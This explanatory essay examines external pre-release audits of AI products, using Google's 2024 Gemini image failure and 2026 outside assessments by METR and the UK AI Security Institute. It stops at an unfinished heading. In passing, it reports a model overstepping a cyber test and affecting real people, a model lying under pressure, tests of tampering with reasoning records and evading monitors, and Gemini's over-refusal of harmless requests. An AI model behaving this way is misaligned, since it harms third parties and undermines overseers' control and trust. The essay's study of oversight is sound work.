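# External audits of AI products before release: what they check and whether they have prevented failures

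## What is an external audit before release, and how does it differ from testing a model?

An external audit of an AI product is a structured check by people outside the company that developed it. The auditors assess whether the company's claims about the product are true, or whether the product and the work behind it meet a stated standard. They use evidence from the developer, evidence they gather themselves, or both. An audit before release takes place while the company can still change the product or hold it back.

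Testing a model is narrower than an external audit. The model is the trained software at the core of a product such as a chatbot. A tester gives it a set of inputs and records the outputs, which show how it behaves under those conditions. An auditor may also examine who wanted that behaviour, who read the results and who decided they were good enough.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The benefit to the public depends on whether the companies hire these auditors to conduct audits or to test models.

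### Audits, evaluations, reviews and certificates

People in AI policy frequently use "auditing", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" as synonyms, according to *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT). The more careful definitions of an audit have much in common. The *Glossary of Terms* (2024) from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, describes an AI audit as an evaluation of "performance and/or process against transparent criteria", and reserves the term for independent evaluations. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) likewise have the auditor examine a company's records and activities as well as its technology.

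Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use "audit" more narrowly in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, to mean a check of outcomes, mostly after deployment. They call the wider exercise "assurance", partly because "audit" sounds punitive to them. They also cite an older distinction between process audits, which examine how a company governs and controls its work, and technology-oriented audits, which examine the properties of the AI system. A process audit of a product follows the chain of decisions that produced it.

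A model evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. Developers run evaluations, and so do outside groups such as the nonprofit METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute, which test models for dangerous capabilities. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators get only the access an ordinary user has.

Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail, so that someone can fix the fault. Both company staff and outside specialists do it. Bogen points out that it serves two different aims, so a company that has red-teamed for one has not covered the other. A red team looking for unforeseen harms needs a broad mix of people who are free to choose what they try. A team checking whether a particular safeguard works needs experts in that kind of attack, and perhaps a fixed protocol for counting failures.

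A compliance review checks whether a company follows its own rules. Many leading developers publish these rules in a safety framework, which states which risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies with such a framework in May 2025. A company can comply fully with weak rules, so judging the framework itself requires a separate adequacy review. The paper's list of possible reviewers includes the Big Four accounting firms, consultancies, law firms, security auditors and model evaluators, which suggests that this work is far from a settled profession.

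Certification confirms that an organisation conforms to a published standard. For AI, the relevant standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers an organisation's management system for AI. Specialised certification bodies do the auditing, and a companion standard from ISO (2025) sets out the competence they need. IEC (2025), its co-publisher, classes the activity as third-party conformity assessment. Because the certificate applies to the management system, it does not certify how a particular chatbot behaves.

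An outside assessor is any external body that does any of this, and much of what outside assessors do is not auditing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes some of their work as supplementation, in which a developer that lacks the expertise or staff for a specialised test brings in people who can run it. Those people add capacity but may never review the developer's claims.

Buck, who works at the AI safety group Redwood Research, usefully separates generating facts from analysing evidence in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*. METR's staff generate facts when they test a model for dangerous capabilities, and analyse evidence when they review a risk report that Anthropic has written about its own models. Buck finds it odd that proposals like Brundage and colleagues' put both under one heading, since they require different skills and outsiders will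 probably produce only a small share of the relevant facts. This seems right as advice on staffing, but a definition of an external audit should still include both activities, because an auditor who only reads the developer's evidence will miss whatever the developer failed to test, and one who only runs tests won't learn what the company did with the results.

### How a product gets to the public

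The product process is the chain of decisions from a product's goals to its eventual withdrawal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fairly full account of the company's own process. Kim and colleagues' general list starts earlier, with the reason for building the product at all. For an invented homework chatbot for pupils aged 11 to 14, the process would run roughly as follows.

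1. Goals and policy. The company decides whom the product serves, what it should do and what it must refuse. The homework chatbot is to give hints, withhold finished answers, and forward any message about self-harm to a member of staff.
2. Data and tuning. Engineers start from a general-purpose model and train it further on examples of good replies. Then they have it write replies of its own, score these by several reward signals, and adjust the model towards the higher scores. The choice of signals and their relative weight shape the behaviour that results. If pupils' thumbs-up ratings count for a lot, the chatbot may drift towards handing out answers.
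3. System instructions. The developer writes standing text that the model receives with every conversation, and sets up the filters and tools around it. Staff can change all of this without retraining the model.
4. Tests. OpenAI lists automated question sets, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, safety evaluations, red-teaming for its most capable models and riskier products, and a trial with a small number of users.
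5. Launch review. Someone weighs the results and decides. A bad result does not always stop a launch. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that some of its safety evaluations could block a release, while its measures of hallucination and deception had served more to track progress. It said it would start treating such problems as grounds for blocking.
6. Monitoring. Staff watch how people use the product and read the complaints.
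7. Withdrawal. The company restores an earlier version or takes the product down. One full rollback in April 2025 took OpenAI around 24 hours.

Several of the people Kim and colleagues interviewed said that, in practice, the stages blend together and teams go back to earlier ones.

### Two faults in the homework chatbot

Suppose an outside tester gets access to the chatbot a month before release. She sends it 200 requests in which the pupil claims that a teacher has allowed the full answer, and in 140 of them the chatbot gives the full solution, which breaks the company's policy. She can prove this with transcripts, and the engineers can retrain the model and run the same 200 requests again. She needed only the model and a copy of the policy from the company.

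Now suppose a pupil in the small user trial writes that he wants to hurt himself. The chatbot replies sensibly, gives him a helpline number and forwards the message to a staff inbox, as the policy requires. It passes every test, but the employee responsible for the inbox has moved to another team and nobody has taken over. No prompt to the model can reveal that. An auditor finds it by asking who is on duty and requesting the log of what that person did with the messages from the trial.

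Kim and colleagues found similarly mundane process faults in practice. They interviewed four people who had worked on a document-tagging tool at a large private firm. One said the project began because the business was eager to show that it was doing something with AI. Another said the team ended up "building something that no one was asking for". Nobody had properly consulted the intended users, who received the tool badly in testing, and the firm never deployed it. Measuring how accurately the tool tagged documents would not have revealed why the project failed.

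The distinction between auditing and testing is not always this clear, because a mistake in goals or tuning often shows in the outputs too, as it did in 2024 when Google had to pause Gemini's generation of images of people. In such a case, a tester might notice the faulty outputs, while an auditor examining the development process might find the mistake that caused them, possibly sooner.

### Before release, once a year, or afterwards

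*Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) divides audits by when they happen. Before deployment, auditors must rely on tests that imitate the expected use. Afterwards, they can examine what the system did with real people, either at regular intervals or in response to an event. Outsiders can often study a public product's behavior without permission, but before release they need an invitation or a law that gives them access.

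Existing laws do not necessarily tie audits to releases. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes an annual audit of large developers' compliance with the Illinois act and of their internal controls, starting in 2028 at the earliest. The more demanding proposals from Homewood and colleagues also call for a review every twelve months. An annual audit suits things that change slowly, such as who has authority to stop a launch, better than it suits products. OpenAI made five major updates to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT within about a year of its launch, so a yearly audit would have come after most of them. Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want reviews at each major release as well as periodic ones.

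Outside testing of a finished model comes late in the period before release, when the launch date may already be fixed and changing goals would be expensive. Kim and colleagues argue that if a company can afford only one outside check, the best time for it may be at the very start, before anyone has built anything. Their evidence is thin, consisting of two projects examined in retrospect and six interviews with experts. Their reasoning is still sensible, because the tagging tool's main fault was present before the tool was built.

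An audit after a failure can explain what happened and help to stop a repeat. It cannot have prevented the failure it investigates.

### When an audit counts as prevention

An audit prevents a failure only if it covers the fault, detects it, and changes what the developer does, and if the developer would not have fixed the fault anyway. Even a careful and honest audit may not meet these conditions, which follow from the meaning of "prevent" rather than from a published standard.

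An audit can easily fail to cover the product people use. Suppose auditors check the homework chatbot thoroughly, but a week later a product manager loosens the system instructions and ships that version. The auditors' findings are then correct only for a version nobody uses. Brundage and colleagues call the general mistake an abstraction error, which means drawing a wrong conclusion about the whole from correct findings about one part. It also happens when a company offers its safest model for inspection and runs a riskier one elsewhere.

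An audit can examine the right part of a product and still miss a fault. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessors intend. For example, testing the homework chatbot in polite, well-spelled English may reveal little about how it responds to a tired twelve-year-old. Homewood and colleagues note that employees may censor themselves when a reviewer interviews them, though they also cite research in which staff told reviewers about problems they had kept from senior management. How much to trust an audit that finds no faults depends on how much access the auditor had and how thoroughly they worked, which some proposals grade as an assurance level.

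Someone then has to act on the audit's findings. If a report on the unread inbox arrives two days before launch and is filed without any action, the pupils are no safer. Diakopoulos writes that the information auditors produce does not guarantee accountability, because other people must understand it and use it. Homewood and colleagues set out what a company might do on learning that it has broken its own safety framework. The options range from delaying certain launches until it complies in every area to delaying nothing, as in their "minimalist" version of a review.

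The hardest condition to establish is that the developer would not have fixed the fault anyway. If the company's engineers found the "my teacher allowed it" trick in March and repaired it in April, an auditor who reported it in May prevented nothing. Even when the developer repairs a fault after an outside report, its own staff might have caught it in the remaining weeks. Brundage and colleagues mention safety problems that the British and American government institutes found before release and that developers then corrected. Such cases meet the first three conditions, but judging the fourth requires knowing what the developer had already found and what it planned to do.

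An audit prevents a failure only if all four conditions hold, so the overall chance can be low even when each condition is likely. If each held 80 per cent of the time, given that the earlier ones did, an audit would prevent the failure about 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). The 80 per cent is invented, and for some faults the true figure could be close to zero or 100 per cent.

This measure misses one effect of audits. A team that expects an auditor may do better work beforehand, which both Brundage and colleagues and Homewood and colleagues count as a benefit. The auditor then finds nothing because the team has already prevented the problems, and no single audit report can show that the audit was the reason. Detecting this effect would require comparing developers who expected an audit with similar ones who did not.

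## What went wrong with Gemini's images, and could an outside audit have caught it?

In early February 2024, Google added an image generator to its chatbot, which it renamed from Bard to Gemini that month. About three weeks later, Google stopped it from generating pictures of people because many of them were obviously wrong. Google explained the fault publicly, and one critic responded by calling for independent audits, so the case is a good test of what an auditor could have done.

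### What users saw and how Google responded

Gemini produced images of Black founding fathers and a female pope, and showed gay couples to users who had asked for straight ones, according to Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024). Deedy Das, a former Google engineer, told Allyn (2024), in *Google races to find a solution*, that he asked for pictures of Australians and got three Asian people and a Black person. Gemini also drew Black soldiers when asked for German soldiers from the 1940s, and often refused to draw white people. Complaints spread on X from around 20 February, and much of the anger came from the American right.

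In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) attributed the failure to two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, but the tuning made no exception for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Over time, the model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive. Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before the feature could generate pictures of people again.

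On 27 February Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a memo that some of Gemini's responses were "completely unacceptable" and promised "improved launch processes, robust evals and red-teaming". Semafor published the full memo in *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* (2024). Co-founder Sergey Brin said at a San Francisco event that Google had "definitely messed up" and that this was "mostly due to not thorough testing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on*).

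Quiroz-Gutierrez put the parent company's loss in market value at $90 billion. The blogger Mowshowitz (2024), in *The Gemini Incident Continues*, thought investors did not care much, and pointed out that the shares were down only 1.5 per cent over five days when trading opened on 26 February.

### Why the pictures came out wrong

Image generators learn from pictures on the internet, where, as Allyn notes, more of the doctors are men and more of the chief executives are white. Without correction, a generator will repeat that pattern. Google had a particular reason to worry about race, because in 2015 its photo app had labelled Black people as gorillas. To counter the pattern, it added an instruction that users could not see to each request, asking for more diverse pictures.

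OpenAI's DALL-E 3 had rewritten users' requests before Gemini did, according to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*. The article partly defended the practice, arguing that a chatbot often has no information about who is using it or what kind of people they expect to see, so several different pictures are more likely to include a suitable one.

Solana's article *Google's Culture of Fear* gives the most detailed description of Gemini's version. It relies on unnamed employees and appeared in an outlet openly hostile to Google's diversity policies. According to the article, the chatbot passed each image request to a smaller language model, which rewrote it. "Show me an auto mechanic" might become a request for an Asian mechanic, an African American woman holding a wrench, and so on. Engineers had trained the rewriting model on examples that another language model produced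 from several pages of diversity instructions. The image model then checked the rewritten request against safety rules, drew the pictures and checked those too. Google's public explanation is consistent with this account but does not include these details.

If this is roughly right, the image model may have drawn exactly what the rewritten request described. Raghavan stressed that the Gemini app was separate from the underlying models, including Imagen 2, which drew the pictures. An outside tester with access only to Imagen 2 would probably have missed the fault.

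### Did anyone at Google know before the launch?

After the pause, a claim circulated that a manager had overridden an internal review. It came from one anonymous former employee in Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, who said that reviewers judged the product unsafe, and that Jen Gennai, then head of Google's Responsible Innovation team, edited their responses and sent the product to leadership anyway. The article calls the product "Gemini, formerly known as Bard", so a reader could easily assume the review concerned the image generator.

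It almost certainly concerned Bard's first launch, in March 2023. The source talks about Bard's data and about losing to ChatGPT, and Gennai's defence was that Bard was only a preview. Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) had described the same episode ten months before the image failure. The Bard story also has more support than one anonymous source. Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter, and Business Insider relayed a New York Times report in which two people said two reviewers had recommended blocking Bard.

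Gennai told Bloomberg that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to a group of senior leaders, who chose a limited experimental launch. Google told Fox Business that the former employee's claims were old and did not accurately reflect how it launches products. The episode is evidence of how Google treated a bad review in 2023, but not of whether anyone reviewed the historical pictures.

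There is less evidence about the image feature itself. SiliconANGLE's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls inaccurate Gemini responses ‘unacceptable,’ promises fix* (2024) relays a Bloomberg report that Google allowed pictures of people only after multiple internal reviews, but had not tested all the ways the feature might go wrong. Solana's sources say the team had received warnings about "overdiversification" before launch, but nobody has confirmed this. Mowshowitz observed that Google did not say in its explanation how it could have been unaware of such an obvious problem.

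A third account describes warnings about a different fault, racial stereotyping. Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025) summarises a Wired article in which a former employee said that staff testing an unfiltered version had asked for more time. In that version, for example, the word "rapist" tended to produce pictures of dark-skinned people. The testers also urged the product team to block pictures of people altogether, which would have prevented the February failure even if nobody had noticed the fault that caused it. Android Authority suggests that Google instead overcorrected in response to this feedback, which is plausible but a guess.

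### Toscano's proposal and other demands

Joe Toscano, a former Google consultant who runs the company DataGrade, thought Google had launched too early to catch up with its competitors. In Fox Business' *Former Google consultant says Gemini is what happens when AI companies go*, he proposed "algorithmic audits", similar to audits of financial statements, by specialists independent of the company. A company that disliked its rating could not pay another firm for a better one, and there would be controls to stop the industry from capturing its regulators. Companies would have to record at least the decisions behind an AI system, the people involved and the training data. Toscano conceded that even with these records it is "almost impossible" to untangle fully how a machine learning system reached a result.

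Toscano compared the audits to drug tests in professional sport, which can happen at any time. Surprise visits make it harder for a company to prepare a clean version for the auditor, but they are a poor way to catch a fault before a particular launch. Suppose an auditor visits on one random day each quarter, and the faulty version of a product exists for six weeks before release. The chance of a visit during those six weeks is less than half (6 ÷ 13, or 46 per cent, if they all lie in one quarter). To catch the fault in Gemini's images reliably, Toscano's scheme would also have needed an audit tied to the release.

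Other prominent critics mostly wanted different remedies. The New York Post's *Heads should roll over Gemini, therapy culture = sad kids* quotes the statistician Nate Silver, who wanted Google to withdraw Gemini and give the public "a thorough accounting", with scrutiny from regulators and shareholders if it refused. That comes closest to a demand for outside review, but the review would have followed the failure. The technology writer Ben Thompson called for Pichai to resign. Senator Lummis's office wrote to Google to ask which decisions had led to the pictures and how the company would change its training processes to catch such problems before future releases.

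Several of these critics were really objecting to Google's strategy, either its haste or its politics. An auditor could check whether Google had met its own standard for launching, but it is much less clear what standard she would use to decide that a company was moving too fast.

### Auditing the image feature stage by stage

If Google had hired an auditor two months before the launch and given her access to the staff, the documents and the complete product, we can only guess what she would have found, though the public record gives some idea of where to look.

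The auditor would start by asking for the document that set out what the feature should draw. It needed to cover users who name no particular group, users who name one, and users who imply one by mentioning a time or place. Raghavan's post clearly covers all three. Pictures of football players should show a range of people, a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce one, and requests for historical scenes should show people accurately. If the pre-launch document covered only the first case, the auditor could have reported the gap without generating any pictures.

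Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her, argued in Time that Gemini's developers had foreseen the danger of showing too many white people but had not worked through foreseeable uses such as historical pictures. She guessed that the people best at this kind of work had too little power. Mitchell was no longer at Google, so she was inferring this from the pictures.

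To check the data and tuning, the auditor would ask for the examples used to teach the system to vary people, and count how many showed a request it should leave unchanged. If Solana's description is right, a set of ten thousand examples with no popes or Vikings would have been a strong warning. The auditor would also ask whoever wrote the diversity instructions what exceptions they had considered.

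An auditor might have found the problem most quickly by checking the system instructions. She could have asked for a hundred users' requests from an internal trial, each next to the rewritten version that the image model received. Anyone reading "1940s German soldier" beside a rewritten request for soldiers of several races would have seen the problem. She could have examined the filters in the same way. Allyn reports that Google had blocked requests for Nazis but "1940s German soldier" got through, so someone had considered the subject but blocked only the obvious word. It is unknown whether Google kept the records needed for this comparison.

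The auditor would then look at the tests and run some of her own. She might write thirty requests that name no group, thirty that name one and thirty that imply one, such as "a US senator in the 1800s". She would check whether the pictures varied when they should and matched the request when they should. She would also swap "white" for "Black" in otherwise identical requests and compare how often Gemini refused. These tests need only a small sample and no rare expertise. If Gemini had got 10 per cent of historical requests wrong, thirty of them would have had a 96 per cent chance of producing at least one failure (1 − 0.9³⁰). The real rate was probably much higher, given how many users got such pictures.

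An auditor would also need to test for too little diversity. *Google's AI problems expose deeper industry dilemma* (Albergotti, 2024) describes asking OpenAI's DALL-E for a group of orthopaedic surgeons and getting five white men, even though OpenAI's rules required equal representation. An auditor who looked only for too much diversity could have pushed Google back towards the stereotypes it was trying to avoid.

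At the launch review, an auditor would ask who approved the feature, which results they had seen and which objections they had set aside. She would interview the testers without their managers present. If Wired's source is right, one of them would have told her about the request for more time. She would also have to establish whether reports from the Bard period were still true by early 2024. Victor wrote in *Google’s ‘Wartime’ Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture* that legal reviews of new Bard features could start and finish within a day. The former employee who spoke to Fox Business said that product teams could refuse reviewers' requests for tests, and that some reviewers had no technical background.

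Monitoring matters most for the second fault, excessive caution. Raghavan wrote that it grew "over time", but not whether this happened before or after the launch. If it happened before, an auditor could have run the same harmless requests on successive versions and seen refusals rise. If it happened afterwards, no test before release could have measured it, and the auditor could only have checked that Google planned to keep counting refusals.

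An outside auditor would probably have found little wrong with Google's arrangements for withdrawing the feature. Google could stop Gemini from generating images of people while leaving the rest of the chatbot running, and it did so within days of the complaints.

### Would the audit have prevented the failure?

One of the four conditions for prevention is that Google would not have fixed the fault without an audit. That condition was met, because Google released the feature with the fault in it.

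An outside audit would have examined the prompt-rewriting step only if the auditor's instructions covered it. A process audit of the whole product would have included it. An assessment of Imagen 2 alone would not have, and neither would one that looked only for severe dangers such as help with weapons. An auditor who did examine that step would probably have caught the fault, because it was common and easy to see. But the auditor would still have had to think of requesting historical pictures, which Google's own reviewers either failed to do or did without effect.

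The hardest condition to judge is whether Google would have acted, and Bloomberg's report on Bard gives reason to doubt it. Gennai told her colleagues in December 2022 that a product needed to score 100 per cent on child safety, but that 80 or 85 per cent might be enough for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias. Suppose Google still used such a threshold in 2024 and scored products by a simple average. If historical requests made up 5 per cent of the test set and 60 per cent of them failed, an otherwise perfect product would still score 97 per cent and pass easily. To show how embarrassing the historical failures were, an auditor would have had to report them separately, with examples.

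Google took the fault very seriously once the public had seen it. If executives had seen the same pictures in an auditor's report in January, they might have delayed the feature or at least blocked pictures of people, which would have harmed Google much less than what followed. But they might instead have called it a preview and launched it, as they had with Bard. An outside audit could quite easily have caught the fault, but we can be much less confident that it would have stopped the release.

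### Would ordinary testing have been enough?

Brin's diagnosis suggests a simpler remedy than an outside audit. A Google employee could have written the ninety requests in an afternoon and seen the results that day, without contracts or confidential access for outsiders. Mitchell's remedy is also internal. She wants people who are good at foreseeing how a product will be used to have a say during its development.

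This objection is largely right about detection. But Google already had internal testing, several reviews of this feature and, since 2023, a team for finding faults in its AI products. Yash Sheth, another former Google engineer, told Allyn that the company tests its products extensively but on its own staff, who are "in the same bubble". An outsider might have asked different questions, though Google could have gained some of that benefit by giving a few thousand ordinary users early access. A short trial might still have missed the problem, since more than two weeks passed between the public launch and the wave of complaints.

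What an outside auditor could have added depends on which account of the launch is true. If Brin is right that the testing was too limited, an auditor could mainly have read the test plan and pointed this out, which a competent colleague could also have done. If Solana's sources are right that the team already knew about the problem, more testing would have achieved nothing. An auditor's report might then have helped by reaching people above the product team, provided they had the authority to delay the launch and were willing to use it.

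Google chose to strengthen its own process. In April 2024, Google's *Building for our AI future* announced that the company was standardising launch requirements for AI features, investing more in red-teaming and moving some of its responsibility teams closer to the people who build the models. In February 2025, Google's *AI Responsibility Update* described red-teaming by both internal and external teams. The external teams look for faults, but this is still some way short of the independent audits Toscano had proposed.

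## What do outside assessors check before a major release today?

In 2026, outside assessors mostly test finished or nearly finished models for a few severe risks, such as help with cyber attacks or biological weapons. With that focus, few would have had reason to test Gemini's pictures of German soldiers. Assessors typically get a few days or weeks with the model. The developer decides whether to invite them, and often which subject they cover.

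### One engagement, from contract to publication

METR has published short accounts of its work on several of Anthropic's Claude models, most recently Claude Mythos 5.2, which was released on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mythos is the same model as the public Fable, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. The steps below also draw on METR's accounts of earlier models where those are more detailed.

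1. Contract. METR (2026) worked under an unpaid agreement that covered one subject, AI research and development. If a model could do this research alone, it might produce more powerful models faster than people could check them.
2. Access. Anthropic let METR use the model through an API, an interface for sending requests and receiving replies. With Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) could also read the model's reasoning, the text it writes while working towards an answer.
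3. Time allowed. METR had 10 business days with Mythos 5.1.
4. Tests. The most informative test of Mythos 5.2 was a restricted version of NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Mythos 5.1 also had to carry out open-ended research and write a report on it.
5. Questions to the developer. Anthropic answered a questionnaire and made a researcher available for an interview. For Mythos 5.1 it also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks.
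6. Report. By 23 September, METR had concluded that Mythos 5.2 was "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". It thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but it was uncertain.
7. Developer's reply. Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft before METR approved the final text.
8. Publication. Anthropic included the summary in its system card, and METR posted it on its own website on the day of the release.

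For Mythos 5.1, METR relied primarily on what Anthropic had told it and on what it already knew about earlier models and trends, and used its own tests to complement this.

METR tested an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 and recorded its observations 47 days before the release. If Anthropic kept training the model after that, customers got a somewhat different version from the one METR tested. Readers also cannot see what, if anything, Anthropic changed in METR's draft, though METR is open about the arrangement.

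Whether an outside assessment counts as an audit depends on the claim being checked. For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, METR (2026) assessed the claims that using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic and that AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. Checking these claims with evidence from both sides amounts to a small external audit. But METR wrote that it did not try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its own policies, or whether the model had particular alignment properties (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends).

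Developers can give assessors more information than this. METR said it had "much more internal information" for a separate assessment of AI research at Anthropic, which it published that autumn.

### What the main assessors test

METR specialises in testing what models can do on their own over long tasks. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), Apollo's methods draw on interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. The Forum thinks assessors who design their own tests, as METR and Apollo do, may need only a representative version of the model and existing documents, though they may sometimes benefit from a version with limited safety training.

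The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) covers more subjects. A government factsheet, *AI Security Institute* (2025), lists cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence. AISI also gets access to model versions that the public cannot use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations.

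AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It resumed most of its testing around 1 October, after tightening controls on internet access and adding real-time monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released its Astra model during the pause and rated the model's cyber capability "critical". AISI tested Astra, but presumably without the highest-risk cyber tests.

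The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, focuses on national security risks such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) mentions a partner called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which is probably CAISI under a new name. What access CAISI gets is harder to establish, partly because the government has kept its model-testing framework confidential.

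None of these bodies is guaranteed a chance to test a model before release. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). AISI did test Mythos 5.2 two months later.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 and its public counterpart mentions outside testing of AI research ability, cyber safeguards and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to hijack the model. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article, summarises some of AISI's results for OpenAI's and Google's models. METR (2026) describes an earlier test of Mythos 5. These documents report the following outside work on six models from 2026.

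| Model | Developer | Outside assessor | What the assessor examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | METR | Performance on 38 hard software tasks |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | METR and others | AI research ability, cyber safeguards, prompt injection |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | METR | Whether the model speeds up AI research |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | METR, AISI | AI research ability, escape from a restricted environment, test awareness |
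| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | AISI, METR | Solving problems without written working (AISI), tampering with its own reasoning records (METR) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | AISI | Signs that the model knows someone is reading its reasoning |

### The Frontier Model Forum's three functions

The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways developers can use outside assessors: confirmation, robustness, and supplementation, which means extra help with the developer's own tests.

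Confirmation means checking the developer's own assessment. An assessor can repeat a test, which is most useful when the result was close to a danger threshold. She can also review a test's method without running it. She may find, for example, that a quiz about pathogens measures general knowledge of microbiology and reveals little about whether the model could help someone make a weapon. The Forum recommends reviewing the method early, while the developer can still redesign the test. In a "holistic review", the assessor checks the whole argument, from the test results to the decision to release the model, for weak inferences and unstated assumptions.

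Robustness means testing the same safety claims by different methods. Assessors may use their own tasks, as METR does, or attack the safeguards as a criminal would. A conclusion is more credible when people reach it by different methods.

A holistic review comes closest to a process audit, but it relies on documents. The Forum concedes that documents describe the intended design, which may differ from what the company runs. A reviewer who read only the plans for the homework chatbot would not learn that nobody was reading its inbox.

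The Forum wants assessors to receive only the minimum information they need, to protect things like training data and model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors primarily need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none. Chiodo is right about faults like the unread inbox, but a good test and enough time with the model matter more for questions such as whether a model can write working attack software.

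The Forum represents developers, and its account covers methods its members have "used or considered", so the inclusion of holistic reviews is not evidence that they are common.

### Voluntary federal testing in the United States

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that lets the federal government examine the most advanced AI systems for national security risks before release. Developers take part voluntarily, and the government has up to 30 days for each review, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had refused to sign a similar order because he feared it would weaken America's lead in AI.

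The director of the National Security Agency leads the process of deciding which models qualify and which "trusted partners" get early access. The White House said it wanted companies to share their most advanced cyber models so that the government could secure critical infrastructure and strengthen its own defences, and that it was not overseeing all new models. Sharing models early gives the government time to prepare for a dangerous one as well as a chance to test it. The review has little to do with whether a chatbot treats its users well.

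Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called it a step in the right direction, but thought it left too much to the NSA director's discretion. He feared the government could use it against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic, which was in a legal dispute with the administration over a Pentagon contract.

The government gave the largest AI companies a framework for these reviews but did not publish it. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations asked Trump in a letter to release it. The signatories included politically opposed groups such as Americans for Prosperity and the Center for American Progress. They accepted that some parts might need to stay secret, but asked for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argued that secrecy puts smaller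 and open-source developers, who have not seen the rules, at a disadvantage and leaves Congress to write AI laws without knowing how the existing process works.

The complaint seems justified, since the government could publish its criteria without revealing how to attack a power station. Until it does, the public learns little from hearing that a model has been through federal review, because nobody outside the process knows what the reviewers looked for or what result would have worried them.

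### What outside testers usually leave out

Developers also test for less catastrophic faults. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 has sections on child safety, suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, political even-handedness and election integrity. But Anthropic describes these as its own standard evaluations, and it ran most of the tests in the card itself. A parent who wants to know how the model responds to a depressed teenager therefore has to rely largely on Anthropic's own account.

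Developers' own reports sometimes include unfavorable results. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 gave bad answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent models did. It was also less honest under pressure and more often followed instructions to lie when it assessed the harm as low. An outside assessor could have checked how large these problems were and whether Anthropic's tests had missed others.

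Tone gets even less outside attention, although a chatbot that flatters or lectures its users can embarrass a company as badly as Gemini's pictures did. This is partly because outside testing developed around safety frameworks, which concern extreme harms. The Frontier Model Forum excludes general performance tests, regulatory compliance and broader auditing from its account. People also agree more easily that a model should not help build a weapon than on how warm or politically neutral it should be. An assessor can leave that disagreement unsettled and check whether the product meets the developer's own written standard, as an auditor could have done with Gemini.

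Outside assessors don't usually examine the launch decision either. Anthropic says outside results contribute to its launch decisions. Assessors can report a worrying result, but they do not normally see who read it, what else those people considered or why they went ahead. For Mythos 5.1, METR interviewed a member of a team that tracks AI research capabilities, which is a better way to learn about the model than about how Anthropic approves a release.

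### Short testing periods

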